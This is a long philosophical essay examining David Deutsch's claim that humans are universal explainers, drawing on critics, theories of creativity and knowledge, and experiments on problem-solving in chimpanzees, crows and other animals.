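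A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, cannot form the idea of a question, and Wolpert wonders whether humans lack other ideas that are just as basic. He is asking about ideas we can't form, rather than questions we can state but never answer. The Santa Fe Institute quotes another example from a version he wrote for the magazine Aeon. His dog can sit on command and fetch a ball, but he suspects it cannot imagine that the metal can its food comes in was once rock.

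He also draws on the theory of computation, which shows what a ranking of minds might be like. No ordinary computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. A computer with an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers this question correctly, could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But it could not work out, for every program that uses the oracle, whether that program will stop. That would take a stronger oracle, which would have the same limit for programs that use it, and so on without end. Extra memory would not let us match a mind with an oracle. But nobody has found anything in physics that works as an oracle, and if Deutsch's version of the Church-Turing principle is true, no extraterrestrial has one either.

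### Would such a limit explain anything?

Patel asked Deutsch whether some questions might be insoluble in principle, such as why there is something rather than nothing. Deutsch admitted that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He argued that every proposed limit is a bad explanation, because one could say the same about anything. He compared such limits to the theory that someone had replaced Patel a minute earlier with a robot that would speak prearranged lines. Nobody could refute that theory by experiment on the spot, but that is no reason to believe it. In his 2011 book, he more harshly called the idea of a realm that only superhumans could explain an appeal to the supernatural, no more justified than belief in Persephone and the other gods.

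Deutsch accepts a limit when someone can explain why it exists. For example, he accepts mathematicians' argument that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof could settle them. He doesn't think this would stop anyone from understanding physics. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists would write the function as $f(x)$ and study its properties. They could still understand the law, though they could predict less.

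His charge is fair against someone who declares a problem insoluble without saying what prevents a solution. McGinn does say, and this has allowed Vlerick to object that economics and epidemiology, which rely on statistics, don't seem to fit McGinn's pattern of elements and laws. Rees extrapolates from one kind of animal to another, much as an astronomer might expect some stars to be too faint for any telescope. An extrapolation like this can be right even though it isn't meant to explain anything.

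Deutsch's own view is also compatible with almost anything, since he can always say that an unsolved problem is not solved yet. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* he is quoted as

 saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", and the word "worth" gives him a further way out.

The comparison with apes has a different weakness, because Rees needs apes to be able to explain some things and not others. Deutsch believes they can't explain anything. If he is right, we know of no explainer with limits, and a chimpanzee's ignorance of quantum theory is not evidence that humans have limits. But if apes can explain even a little, they are the example Rees needs. The evidence about animals therefore matters to the question of human limits too.

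### Picturing something and representing it

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". In the psychological sense, people understand a theory when it makes intuitive sense to them. In the representational sense, they understand part of the world when they have a connected set of ideas that accurately describes it. A student can fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, and still be wrong about why the sun crosses the sky.

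The reverse can happen too. According to quantum theory, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever picture this, but physicists can write down the equations and describe how particles behave. A colour-blind man cannot see red, but he can learn from his wife which objects are red, and he could learn the physics of red light as well as anyone. McGinn's evidence is that the link between brain and mind strikes us as eerie and makes the head spin. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this is evidence about intuition, and that we might be able to find and use a true theory of consciousness that never feels right to us.

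Counterintuitive ideas can also come to seem intuitive. People once found it absurd that the earth moves, or that creatures too small to see can kill a person.

This reply helps Deutsch only if representing something amounts to explaining it. A physicist who can calculate where particles will turn up without understanding what is happening has predictions but no explanation. Vlerick and Boudry also ask for more than prediction, though their quantum example comes close to being only prediction. Deutsch thinks quantum theory does have an explanation, in which the particle's alternatives all happen, in parallel universes. He can accept that nobody is able to picture this, but not that there could be a subject in which humans would forever have only the equations while some other mind understood what they described. Vlerick and Boudry don't claim to have ruled that out, only to have shown that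 McGinn's argument fails.

### When a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind

A brain has finite storage, so it can hold only finitely many different thoughts. If an explanation had more essential parts than a person's brain could store, she could never have the whole of it in mind. It would make little difference to her whether she lacked the memory or the concepts. Critics of Deutsch conclude that a large enough difference in capacity becomes a difference in kind.

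The shortest-route problem is Deutsch's example of a task that is possible in principle but impossible in practice. The number of possible routes grows very quickly as towns are added. With 30 towns there are $29!/2$ possible round trips, or about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$. Measuring one is easy, but a computer that measured a billion every second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to measure them all.

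A new method, however, can greatly extend what a computer can solve in a given time, though limits remain. In 1962 mathematicians published a way of finding the best routes through small groups of towns and reusing them for larger groups. For 30 towns it takes roughly $30^2 \times 2^{30}$ steps, which the same computer could do in about 16 minutes. For 100 towns even this method would take far longer than the age of the universe.

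Deutsch would add memory and speed, as people have done since they began to write. He likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Patel asked what would happen if the universe held only a finite amount of usable matter, which would limit how much anyone could add. Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit, since theories of cosmology change about every ten years. He said any such limit would come from the universe, not from our minds.

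One can object that the understanding would then belong to the person and the equipment together. This hardly matters with a pencil, because although Einstein used notes to keep what he could not hold in his head, he learned the important results and could reason further with them. But if a sealed machine worked for a thousand years and then printed "the theory is true", its owner would understand nothing new.

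The hard cases are in between. Suppose a surgeon adds a little memory to a woman's brain every year, and after fifty years she works out an explanation that would not have fitted in the brain she was born with. She made the guesses and found the mistakes, and she can use the result to answer new questions, so it seems right to say that she understands it. She could not have explained it to the person she was before the first operation. But most adults could not explain a mortgage to their four-year-old selves either, and they don't conclude that they used to have a different kind of mind.

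A series of small operations might also take a dog from fetching balls to understanding quantum theory, so it matters what the surgeon adds. The patient already had the ability to explain if all she adds is memory and speed, but not if she also has to install new ways of forming concepts. In practice the two kinds of addition might be hard to separate, since a mind with a thousand times the memory may need a new way of organising it.

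### Do people differ in what they could understand?

If minds have different limits on what they can understand, some of those differences might exist among people. The podcast episode *Universality and IQ* describes Patel's essay "Contra David Deutsch on AI" as a defence of IQ theory, and contrasts it with podcaster Brett Hall's view that universality gives everyone an equal capacity to learn.

In his interview with Deutsch, Patel asked why people who do badly on literacy tests would also choose badly paid jobs and low marks if they simply had other interests. He thought it simpler to suppose that they have less mental power. Deutsch replied that people have many reasons, good and bad, for avoiding school, and that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes the answer. In a society where every good job required fluent Mandarin, Hall would do menial work, and people might wrongly blame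 his brain. Deutsch also mentioned relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. These examples show that a lack of need can look like a lack of ability, but not that this is the usual explanation when people seem to lack ability. Also, nearly everyone can learn to speak a language, which is not true of quantum theory.

The evidence from genetics is harder for Deutsch to deal with. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked whether the heritability of traits such as IQ limits universal explainers. "It would if it was true," Deutsch said. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, then defended the heritability findings.

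Heritability is the share of the differences within a group of people that goes with genetic differences between them. One way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Suppose the test scores of identical twins correlate at 0.8 and those of fraternal twins at 0.5. The extra genetic similarity has added 0.3, so genes as a whole account for about twice that, or 0.6:

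$$h^2 = 2(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

The twins' shared home accounts for 0.2 of the remaining 0.4, and whatever makes twins in the same home differ accounts for the other 0.2. The calculation assumes that parents and teachers treat fraternal twins as much alike as identical twins. If adults respond to some unnoticed trait, as Deutsch suggests, assumptions of this sort could be wrong.

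Researchers also study twins who grew up apart, compare adopted with biological siblings and, more recently, look for statistical links between people's DNA and their traits. Pinker said that the heritability of almost every measurable psychological trait is well above zero, and always below one. The heritability of intelligence tends to rise as people get older, while the influence of the family home fades. He thinks this may be because adults choose their own surroundings, so that someone with a talent for reading spends more time in libraries.

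Deutsch replied, much as he had to Patel, that the genes might have their effect through a person's looks. He also thinks the debate overlooks creativity. The tennis player Michael Chang was much shorter than most of his rivals, and Deutsch speculates that he became so good because he compensated by putting more thought into the game. Pinker pointed out that even identical twins who grow up together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits. Deutsch would credit much of the remaining variation to what each twin thinks and decides, while Pinker also allows for chance events as the brain develops.

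Ideas and culture alone don't explain this evidence well. If the culture of the home produced most of the differences in intelligence, its influence should not fade as children grow up. The suggestion about looks can be tested. If it is right, unrelated people who look alike should also have similar IQs, and finding that they don't would count against it. Deutsch's view that people can change whatever software their genes supply is more defensible, because it is consistent with high heritability and with Pinker's example of the reader in the library.

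None of these studies measures what a person could understand given unlimited time. If walking speed were entirely genetic, slow walkers could still reach every town that fast walkers reach. Similarly, IQ could be completely heritable and everyone could still be a universal explainer. Deutsch therefore conceded more than he needed to when he said that heritability would be a limit if it were true. The studies are consistent with universality, but they are not evidence that people have it.

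### Which limits would refute universality?

Deutsch defines a universal explainer by comparison with other beings, so a limit that applies to every possible mind does not count against his claim. Vlerick and Boudry give the example of the edge of the visible universe. Neither we nor an extraterrestrial in our position, however clever, could observe anything beyond it. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that there are things no physical device can infer, whatever the laws of physics are. This limit applies to human brains and to anything else that observes or predicts.

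The philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument about bats may also be relevant here. According to The Transmitter, Nagel held that we can never know what it is like to be a bat, and that this prevents us from giving an objective account of conscious experience. An intelligent bat would likewise be unable to know what it is like to be human. If no mind could have the full account, humans are not missing something that another mind could understand, but science still could not explain everything.

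Limits of speed and memory don't refute universality either, provided that a person could add more of both and still do the explaining herself. Refuting it would take an explanation that some other being understood but that a human could not, even with as much time, memory and teaching as she wanted, because of the ways she forms ideas. This is McGinn's cognitive closure, with the added condition that another being can understand what the human cannot. It would refute the no-limit claim but not the threshold claim.

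Wolpert suggests that contact with an alien intelligence might show us some of what we cannot conceive. Suppose extraterrestrials gave us a theory that worked perfectly, and our best physicists could use it but never understand it, extend it or find a mistake in it. Deutsch could reply that they had not finished learning it. That would be reasonable after a year, but it would look much like an excuse if they still could not understand the theory after ten thousand years.

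## What would a bounded form of creativity be?

Deutsch's critics need a coherent description of a creature that can explain some things but not others, whether or not any such creature exists. The creature would have to make guesses that are new to it, test them and learn from the failures, but there would also have to be guesses it could never make.

A bounded form of creativity could be limited in three ways. It could be confined to certain topics, as if a spider were inventive only about webs. It could be limited in depth, so that it covered any topic but only with explanations that have a few parts. Or it could lack some type of concept, such as that of an unseen cause.

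Only the last of these clearly conflicts with Deutsch's claim that a mind which can explain anything can explain everything. More memory might remove a limit of depth, and his definition of a universal explainer allows any amount of memory. A creature that never thinks about the stars may have no interest in them, which he also allows. If it cannot think about them even when it tries, it presumably lacks some concept that astronomy needs, and more memory won't provide it.

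### A learner and a box

Suppose a box of food has a lever that can be up or down, a dial that can point left or right, and a light that can be on or off. A learner can set all three and then pull the lid to find out which settings open the box.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings. A rule determines whether the box opens for each of them, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, and the learner starts with all of them. For any untried setting, the box opens under half the remaining rules and stays shut under the other half, so each trial of a new setting eliminates half the rules. One trial leaves 128 rules, two leave 64, and eight leave one.

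This learner considers every possible rule, so it can never predict the result at a setting it has not tried. Even after seven trials, it has two rules left, and they disagree about the eighth setting. A learner that considers fewer rules can do better. Suppose it can consider only that the box always opens, that it never opens, or that one of the three features decides, in either direction. That makes eight rules, and three well-chosen trials leave one of them. The learner can then predict the result at the five settings it has not tried.

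If the box opens only when the lever is up and the light is on, further trials will eliminate every guess on this second learner's short list. But any learner that predicts something new has to leave out some guesses, or at least prefer some to others. So limits on a creature's guesses don't show that it isn't really guessing.

A learner with a limit of depth might be able to combine two features but not three. It could form only 38 of the 256 rules, because the other 218 depend on all three features. One of those 218 is the rule that the box opens only when the lever is up, the dial points left and the light is on.

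Now suppose that somebody sometimes holds the box shut by putting a magnet under the table. On Monday the learner puts the lever up, the dial left and the light on, and the box opens. On Tuesday it uses the same settings and the box stays shut. Each of the 256 rules gives one answer for those settings, so each is wrong about one of the two days, and two trials have eliminated them all. More trials won't help, because the learner cannot form the idea that something it doesn't see makes a difference.

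A learner that tolerated exceptions might conclude that the box opens about six times in ten when the lever is up. It would avoid getting stuck but would never find the magnet. A person would soon wonder whether the hinge was sticking or somebody was playing a trick on her, and she would eventually look under the table.

### Is the learner guessing and criticising?

The box learner satisfies Popper's simplest description of how knowledge grows, which has three stages: a problem, attempted solutions and elimination. In *All Life is Problem Solving*, Popper (1999) finds these stages even in an amoeba. For science he adds a fourth stage, the new problems that come out of the criticism. The learner does not reach this stage, because the failure of its last rule is an interesting problem that it can do nothing with.

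The learner isn't creative in Deutsch's sense. Its rules predict when the box opens but don't explain why. They also do badly on his test of being hard to vary. After seven trials, the learner could change its prediction for the eighth setting and still fit everything it had seen. After eight trials it can't change anything, but only because its rule has become a list of results.

Whether an idea is creative seems to depend more on how the thinker arrives at it than on whether somebody could have listed it in advance. Every possible thousand-word essay is already in the set of all strings of a thousand English words, and essayists still create their essays. So the fact that all 256 rules existed before the first trial doesn't show that whoever chose the three features did the creative work. A better reason to doubt that finding the rule was creative is that crossing off rules takes no ingenuity.

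A slightly better learner makes a stronger case for bounded creativity. Suppose a different box opens on every second pull, whatever the settings. When all 256 rules have failed, this learner supposes that the box contains a hidden catch with two positions. It guesses that each pull switches the catch's position, predicts that the next pull will fail and the one after will succeed, and tests this. If the guess is wrong, it tries another idea about what moves the catch. Its guesses fit Deutsch's definition of an explanation as an assertion about something unseen that accounts for what is seen.

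But a learner that can imagine only one catch could not understand a lock that needs three moves in the right order. The inside of the lock must be in a different state after zero, one and two correct moves, and a single catch has only two positions. This learner could explain some boxes and not others, so bounded creativity is at least a coherent idea.

The same example shows why Deutsch might expect such a creature to be rare. Two catches have four combined positions, ten have 1,024, and $n$ have $2^n$. A learner that could add any number of catches could describe the behaviour of any mechanism with a finite number of internal states, including any digital computer. The small change from one catch to as many as necessary would take it from describing almost none of these mechanisms to describing all of them. It would still describe only how the hidden parts behave, not what they are, so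 it would treat a magnet as another catch.

### Exploring a way of thinking and changing it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished working within a way of thinking from changing it. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three forms of creativity and argues that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as many poetic images do. Exploratory creativity produces something new within an existing style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes cases of this last kind as the deepest.

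Boden's favourite example of transformation is August Kekulé's discovery that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had thought only of chains. The first box learner can explore but not transform. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to the person who has them, so a child who works out how to open a box may be creative even if many other children have done it before.

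Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned her account into mathematics. He starts with a universe $U$ of all possible concepts. A set of rules $R$ picks out the ones that belong to a particular conceptual space $C$:

$$C = \{c \in U : R \text{ allows } c\}$$

A second set of rules, $T$, describes how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next, and a third, $E$, describes which ideas are worth having. An expert organist who can harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach at sight has the same $R$ as a student struggling to do it for the first time, but a different $T$. So the rules of a subject can allow an idea that somebody working in it is unable to reach.

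The box can illustrate several kinds of failure that Wiggins describes. The learner that faces the magnet has conceptual uninspiration: its space contains no good ideas, so it needs different rules or different standards. Another learner might have the right rule in its space but never reach it, perhaps because it never thinks of touching the dial. Wiggins calls this generative uninspiration, and a better method would fix it. If the box opened purely by chance and the learner accepted only exact rules, no idea in the whole universe would satisfy it. In all these cases, an observer would just see a learner that keeps failing to open a box. Anyone who wants to infer from an animal's failure that it lacks a concept therefore has to rule out that it merely lacks a method.

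### Is changing the space only a larger search?

Wiggins argues that transformation is exploration at a higher level. The rules $R$ and $T$ are written in some language, so one can search the space of all rule sets in that language. Suppose the learner imagines a catch because its designer gave it the instruction "when every rule fails, suppose that there is a catch". Then it has only moved to another part of a larger space that already contained catches, even though it seems to have transformed its way of thinking.

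He also doubts that transformation is always the greater achievement. Changing the rules might add only one uninteresting idea, whereas exploring the existing space might turn up something nobody else could find. But he does require, for transformation specifically, that creators be in some sense aware of the rules they are following. Someone who breaks a rule by accident may get a valuable result, but he would call that serendipity.

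Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives changes to the hypothesis space a much larger role. Building on Popper and Deutsch, he argues that some errors are unreachable for a learner whose hypothesis space is fixed. He thinks present language models have this problem, because training adjusts a model's parameters without changing what its architecture can represent. By that standard, however, people may have it too, because a brain with a given number of neurons has a limited number of possible states, and learning moves it from one of them to another.

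Thomas's better point is that engineers enlarge a language model's space from outside, whereas people invent notations and instruments themselves because they understand that they need them. This difference is real, but it doesn't give a sharp line, because a creature might be able to revise only some of its assumptions this way.

A large enough space would have nothing outside it. A program could go through all possible programs in order of length, running each a little at a time because some never stop, and check which of them reproduce what it has observed. Its space would contain every rule that a computer could follow. A competent programmer could write it in an afternoon, and with unlimited time it would find a match for any box that follows such a rule. But at a billion programs a second, it would need nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe to try all the programs that are 100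 binary digits long.

Nobody would call this program a universal explainer, even though Deutsch's definition allows unlimited time and memory. He could fairly reply that a program which reproduces the observations need not explain them. But the example suggests that it is easy to include every idea somewhere in the space one can search. It is harder to get from a problem to a promising guess in a practical amount of time, and minds could differ by any amount in their ability to do that.

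### From the amoeba to Einstein

Deutsch took his theory of knowledge from Popper, but Popper often stressed how much people have in common with other living things. He liked to say "from the amoeba to Einstein there is only one step". On his account, every organism has expectations about its surroundings, most of them inborn. An apple tree is ready for winter before it comes. A frog can see a fly only when the fly moves, so it can go hungry beside a fly that keeps still. Popper counts the frog as having knowledge despite this limit on what it can notice.

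Popper thought that animals learn by the same method as scientists. In passages collected in *Karl Popper on the growth of knowledge* (Fitz-Claridge, 1996), he says that an animal's first problems arise when its inborn expectations fail, and that all later learning consists of corrections. He included imitation and habit formation in this account, though people usually think of them as passive.

Popper did see a break, and he put it at language and deliberate criticism. An amoeba's theory is part of its body, so a bad enough mistake kills the amoeba. Einstein could write his theory down, examine it as if it were somebody else's, and do his best to refute it without dying if it failed. Popper called the move from a thought to a spoken sentence a step over an abyss, because other people can argue with the sentence.

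Popper's break differs slightly from Deutsch's. Popper described all prescientific knowledge as dogmatic, "whether animal or human", so his break partly separates scientists from other people. He also traced the beginnings of self-criticism to birds' nests and beaver dams, which their makers can inspect and repair. He drew a firmer line at computers, which he did not believe would ever invent important new problems.

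The psychologist Donald Campbell went further towards continuity in a 1960 paper, proposing that all gains in knowledge come from what he called blind variation and selective retention. One process produces variations, another selects among them, and the successful ones are kept and reproduced. *Campbell's Evolutionary Epistemology* (2025) describes this as a universal theory of how systems come to fit their environments better. Campbell meant it to cover the evolution of species, an animal's trial and error, and creative thought.

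A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a regular pattern is blind in Campbell's sense, though not random, because its path doesn't depend on where the aeroplane is. Scientists' guesses seem much better aimed than that. Campbell answered that any skill at guessing is itself knowledge, which somebody or something must have gained earlier by blinder means. For example, a man who has lost his keys looks first in yesterday's coat because he has lost them before. Once he has checked everywhere his experience suggests, he has to search the rest of the house blindly.

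*Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (Nanay 2011) shows that Popper first thought scientific conjectures were random, like mutations, but gave up this view in the 1960s, probably under the influence of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. By 1965 he was saying that organisms learn from their mistakes which trials to avoid. In 1973 he said in a lecture that conjectures are not blind, but in another piece written that year he said that they are.

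The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged the same ideas as a series of four imaginary creatures, each of which would approach the box differently. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, so they would open the box only if ancestors that did so had left more offspring. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, push and pull at it until something works, then repeat it. Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads first, and can reject a bad one without touching the box. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use thinking tools they got from others, such as words, or a pencil to keep track of which settings they have tried. Dennett thought many animals are Popperian to some extent, but that people are far ahead of them in using borrowed tools.

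Deutsch could accept most of this. A Popperian creature needs to predict what will happen when it pulls the lid, and it can do that without knowing why it happens. A shared method doesn't rule out a threshold either. Tallies and decimal numerals are both written marks, and Deutsch still sees a jump between them. Campbell and Dennett do show that there is no obvious contradiction in a creature generating and rejecting possibilities in a limited way.

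### What evolution can and cannot reach

Deutsch believes in a limited form of knowledge creation: biological evolution. A bird's DNA contains knowledge of how to build a wing, and no mind put it there. He told Nautilus that living things create knowledge without explanations, and only about things that affected whether some gene spread. Quasars never affected whether a gene spread, so evolution has produced no knowledge of them, except indirectly by producing people.

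Evolution also has to move in small steps, each of which produces an organism that can survive. In his conversation with Naval, Deutsch pointed out that pterodactyls could get wings only because their ancestors had limbs that could gradually change into wings while still working as limbs of some sort at every stage. His favourite example of something evolution could never produce is a system for deflecting asteroids. A large asteroid hits the earth once in several million years, and in between, an animal with a tenth of the equipment would just waste energy.

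Suppose an organ needs two mutations, each of which is fatal without the other and occurs in one birth in a million. Both occur together in about one birth in a million million. Bacteria are numerous enough for that to happen now and then, but elephants are not. If the organ needs ten such mutations, the odds are one in $10^{60}$, so no species will ever evolve it.

An explanation can cross gaps of this kind. Deutsch imagines an aircraft designer who wonders whether the tailplane should be a single piece. She can state the idea in one sentence, and an engineer can criticise it without anyone building and flying every design in between. She can even consider paper wings without endangering anyone.

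Some people think that creativity is just recombination. Naval, who disagrees, put their case to Deutsch. They argue that people got from banging rocks together to building skyscrapers by small steps, each recombining what they already knew. Deutsch objected only to the word "just". Evolution selects as well as varies, and the ability to fly was not present in the pterodactyl's ancestors, just as a novel is not present in any of the 26 letters it is made of.

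However, the ability to jump does not by itself separate universal explainers from everything else. Our box learner can go straight from one rule to any other, even if a rule in between is false, but it has only 256 rules to choose from. So a creature could make the kind of jumps that Deutsch values in human thought and still have a very small range.

### Are there only two sources of knowledge?

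Deutsch's followers and critics sometimes call his view the two-sources hypothesis. *Knowledge vs. Simul-Knowledge* states it as the claim that all knowledge comes from biological evolution or from human minds. On this view, if a dog opens a door, the knowledge was already in its genes, as a flexible program that evolution created and the dog's experience merely adjusted.

Bruce Nielson, a podcaster sympathetic to Popper and Deutsch, thinks there are other sources of knowledge. Deutsch describes knowledge as information that is adapted to some purpose and tends to cause itself to remain in existence. In *Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?*, Nielson looks for things that fit this description but come from neither source. His examples include the immune system, animal behaviour and machine learning, and he also discusses a robot whose program learned to walk.

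The immune system is his clearest case. The body shuffles pieces of DNA more or less at random to make an enormous variety of B-cells, white blood cells that each carry a differently shaped receptor. When a new virus arrives, a few of these cells happen to fit it. *The Evolving Mind* (1993) describes how these cells then multiply and their copies mutate, a process called clonal selection. The copies that fit better multiply more, and after a week or two the body has cells that fit the virus very well. Some of them survive for years and protect against a second infection.

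The patient did not inherit that final DNA sequence, and nobody thought of it. Yet it is well adapted and was copied because it worked, so it seems to be knowledge by Deutsch's own standard.

A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably describe this as biological evolution, only faster and inside one body. But then "biological evolution" includes any variation and selection in living tissue, and an animal that learns by trial and error may be varying and selecting connections between its nerve cells. The hypothesis would no longer imply that the dog's knowledge came from its genes.

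The defender could instead say that the real knowledge is in the genes that build the immune system, because they supply a general method for dealing with viruses. But human genes also supply whatever general method people use to form theories, and Deutsch would not say that the knowledge in quantum theory came from Einstein's DNA. The defender therefore needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. The obvious reason is that people produce explanations and B-cells do not, but this has nothing to do with how many sources of knowledge there are.

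Nielson proposes a separate name, "simul-knowledge", for adapted information that comes from outside the two sources, and asks whether human knowledge is simply the product of a broader and deeper search. *Campbell vs Deutsch* (Nielson and Johansen, 2025) presents a choice between Campbell's view that knowledge grows everywhere in nature and Deutsch's view that its growth is rare.

One can agree with Campbell about knowledge in general and with Deutsch about explanations. Evolution, immune systems and animals' trial and error could all produce know-how even if only people produce explanations. Deutsch would then have to give up the two-sources hypothesis, and with it his quickest argument for dismissing clever animal behavior. He could keep the threshold, but for each animal that seemed to understand something, he would have to show that it had learned what works without learning why.

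## Do animals form and test conjectures?

In Patel's example, a cat wants to get through a closed door. It climbs onto a countertop, jumps onto the door handle, and the door opens. It has never seen another cat or a person do this. Patel called this a classic cycle of conjecture and refutation, in which the cat theorizes that a creature with its body can open the door this way and tests the theory by jumping. He asked Deutsch how a cat could do that without at least a bounded form of creativity.

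Deutsch thought inborn knowledge could easily explain how animals thrive in places they have never seen before. A wolf's genes give it a program that adapts its behaviour to what it sees, rather than fixed instructions such as turning left at a certain tree. The program can even change the wolf's goal, as when it meets a possible mate and stops chasing a rabbit. Deutsch thinks such programs are far more sophisticated than anything in robotics, but not creative. The program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also get it onto a door handle.

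Patel said he had trouble imagining how a cat's ancestors could have gained the genetic knowledge that jumping on a metal rod makes a wooden plank swing open. Deutsch replied that if those ancestors lived among undergrowth, they needed very good programs for getting through it, or they would have got stuck and starved. To illustrate the limits of such programs, he said that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, and has no concept of briefly making matters worse in order to get out. He added that this manoeuvre isn't complicated, and that an animal could easily have a program for it if its ancestors had often needed one.

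### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts predict the same behaviour as long as the door opens, but their predictions differ if somebody bolts it. If the cat has only a program for jumping at things that give way, it should jump again, perhaps harder, and then give up, much as the dog keeps shaking. If it has made a guess about how the door works, the failure is a new problem, and it might inspect the edge of the door or paw at the bolt.

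The accounts also make different predictions about what a cat will do with a handle screwed to the wall beside the door. A cat that has learned only that jumping on handles lets it through should jump on this one too, but a cat that has guessed that the handle moves something inside the door has no reason to.

A third possibility is that the cat once landed on the handle by accident and remembered what happened. Deutsch would count this kind of learning as part of the inborn program.

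Deutsch's other test is whether the next wolf would do the same thing in the same circumstances. This is hard to apply because two wolves have different memories, so their circumstances are never quite the same. If "circumstances" includes everything an animal has learned, people who think that physical causes determine our thoughts would expect two identical people with identical histories to do the same thing too, but they would not conclude that people are uncreative.

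### How new does an action have to be?

The cat had jumped onto things thousands of times, but presumably never onto a handle to open a door. Whether it did something new depends on how finely one describes what it did, a problem the philosopher Henry Shevlin discusses in *Rethinking creative intelligence*. All behaviour is new if every small difference counts, but hardly any is if only a wholly new type of action counts, since even a poet who tries an unfamiliar form is still writing poetry. We usually agree on whether a person is being creative despite this problem. For example, a comedian seems creative when she picks the right opening joke for tonight's audience, even if she has told all her jokes before.

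There is no such agreement about animals. A New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to get food. Biologists have since linked this apparent invention to the way wild crows of her species bend twigs. A captive cockatoo called Pipin, with no training, took apart a series of five unfamiliar locks in 100 minutes. His steps included pulling out a pin, unscrewing a bolt and working a wheel off a T-shaped bar. A sceptic could answer that parrots routinely pull and twist things with their beaks.

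Most theories of creativity require a new and valuable result and one further condition. Shevlin sorts these further conditions into four groups: an experience such as surprise or a sudden "aha", a purpose guided by understanding, a degree of spontaneity, or a particular sequence of mental steps. An animal could meet one of these and fail another, and a crow cannot report whether it had an "aha" moment. The requirement of value is also hard to apply to animals. Keas, the famously curious parrots of New Zealand, evolved among few predators. Their curiosity became dangerous when people introduced cats and weasels, but this did not make their problem-solving less creative.

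Some researchers respond that creativity comes in degrees. Shevlin thinks this doesn't help unless they can say what there is more or less of, which is a fair warning to anyone who holds the degree view. He takes seriously the proposal that psychologists should stop asking whether animals are creative and study innovation, flexibility and exploration instead, even though he thinks many species probably have most of the abilities we associate with creativity in people.

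Deutsch's narrower meaning avoids some of these difficulties, because an explanation in his sense doesn't require an audience or a feeling. We can ask whether an animal made a guess that was new to it, whether the animal itself tested or criticised that guess, and whether the guess was about a cause it could not see.

Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, in work published in English in 1925, do fairly well on the first two questions. They tried to reach hanging bananas by jumping and failed. Some of them then stood still and looked for a while before suddenly moving boxes under the bananas and climbing up. Critics object that animals solve such problems only when they can already perform each component action. But people also build new ideas from old parts, and Deutsch doesn't think that makes their ideas any less new. A better reason for doubt is that the chimpanzees could see everything that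 mattered, so they didn't need to guess at an unseen cause.

### Traps, stones and water

The trap tube was an early attempt to find out whether animals understand why a solution works. The animal sees food inside a clear horizontal tube with a pit in its floor, and has to push the food out with a stick without losing it in the pit. It could succeed by understanding that things fall, or by following the rule "push the food away from the pit". To find out which, researchers turned the tube over, so that the pit was above the food and harmless. Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist who became the leading sceptic about animals' grasp of causes, tried this with chimpanzees. Only one had learned to avoid the working trap, and it kept avoiding the harmless one, so he concluded that it was following a rule.

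But an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. In *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics*, Silva, Page and Silva found that adult humans given trap-tube problems also showed an unnecessary bias about which end of the tube to put the stick in. Volter and Call (2014) report in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* that the adults tended to avoid harmless traps as well. Since these people presumably knew about gravity, a chimpanzee that avoids harmless traps might know about it too.

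The stick also seems to have made the task harder. In *How great apes perform on a modified trap tube task* (2006), Mulcahy and Call let apes rake the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. They report that two orangutans and a chimpanzee then avoided the trap only when it worked, though all three had failed the original version. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues removed the tool. All eight chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, but they took 40 to 100 trials, which looks more like gradual learning than like testing a guess. Only one could then solve two further tasks that looked nothing like the first.

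New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, and some of them have done better than most apes. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) describes six crows, three of which learned to get food past a trap in a tube. These three still succeeded when the researchers removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole, or turned the tube upside down. They also solved a similar problem on a table, even though it looked quite different.

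The crows were then given a tube with two holes, only one of which had a base and worked as a trap, and they failed. They seemed to have learned that food is lost when it reaches a hole. A crow that thought about why food is lost in a hole should have noticed that the base mattered. So the crows had formed a rule that covered things that looked very different, but there is no sign that the rule was about falling.

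Other experiments with these crows show a similar pattern. After pushing a platform down with their beaks to release food, crows will drop stones on it when it is out of reach. They may have understood that the platform needs a push, or only that something has to touch it. Some crows tried to drop a feather, which suggested they understood only that something has to touch it. In *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, Neilands and colleagues (2016) offered crows heavy objects that would work and very light ones that would not, in different colours. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy ones. They may not even have had an idea of contact, and perhaps were using the object as a stick to reach further, then letting go when it turned out to be too short.

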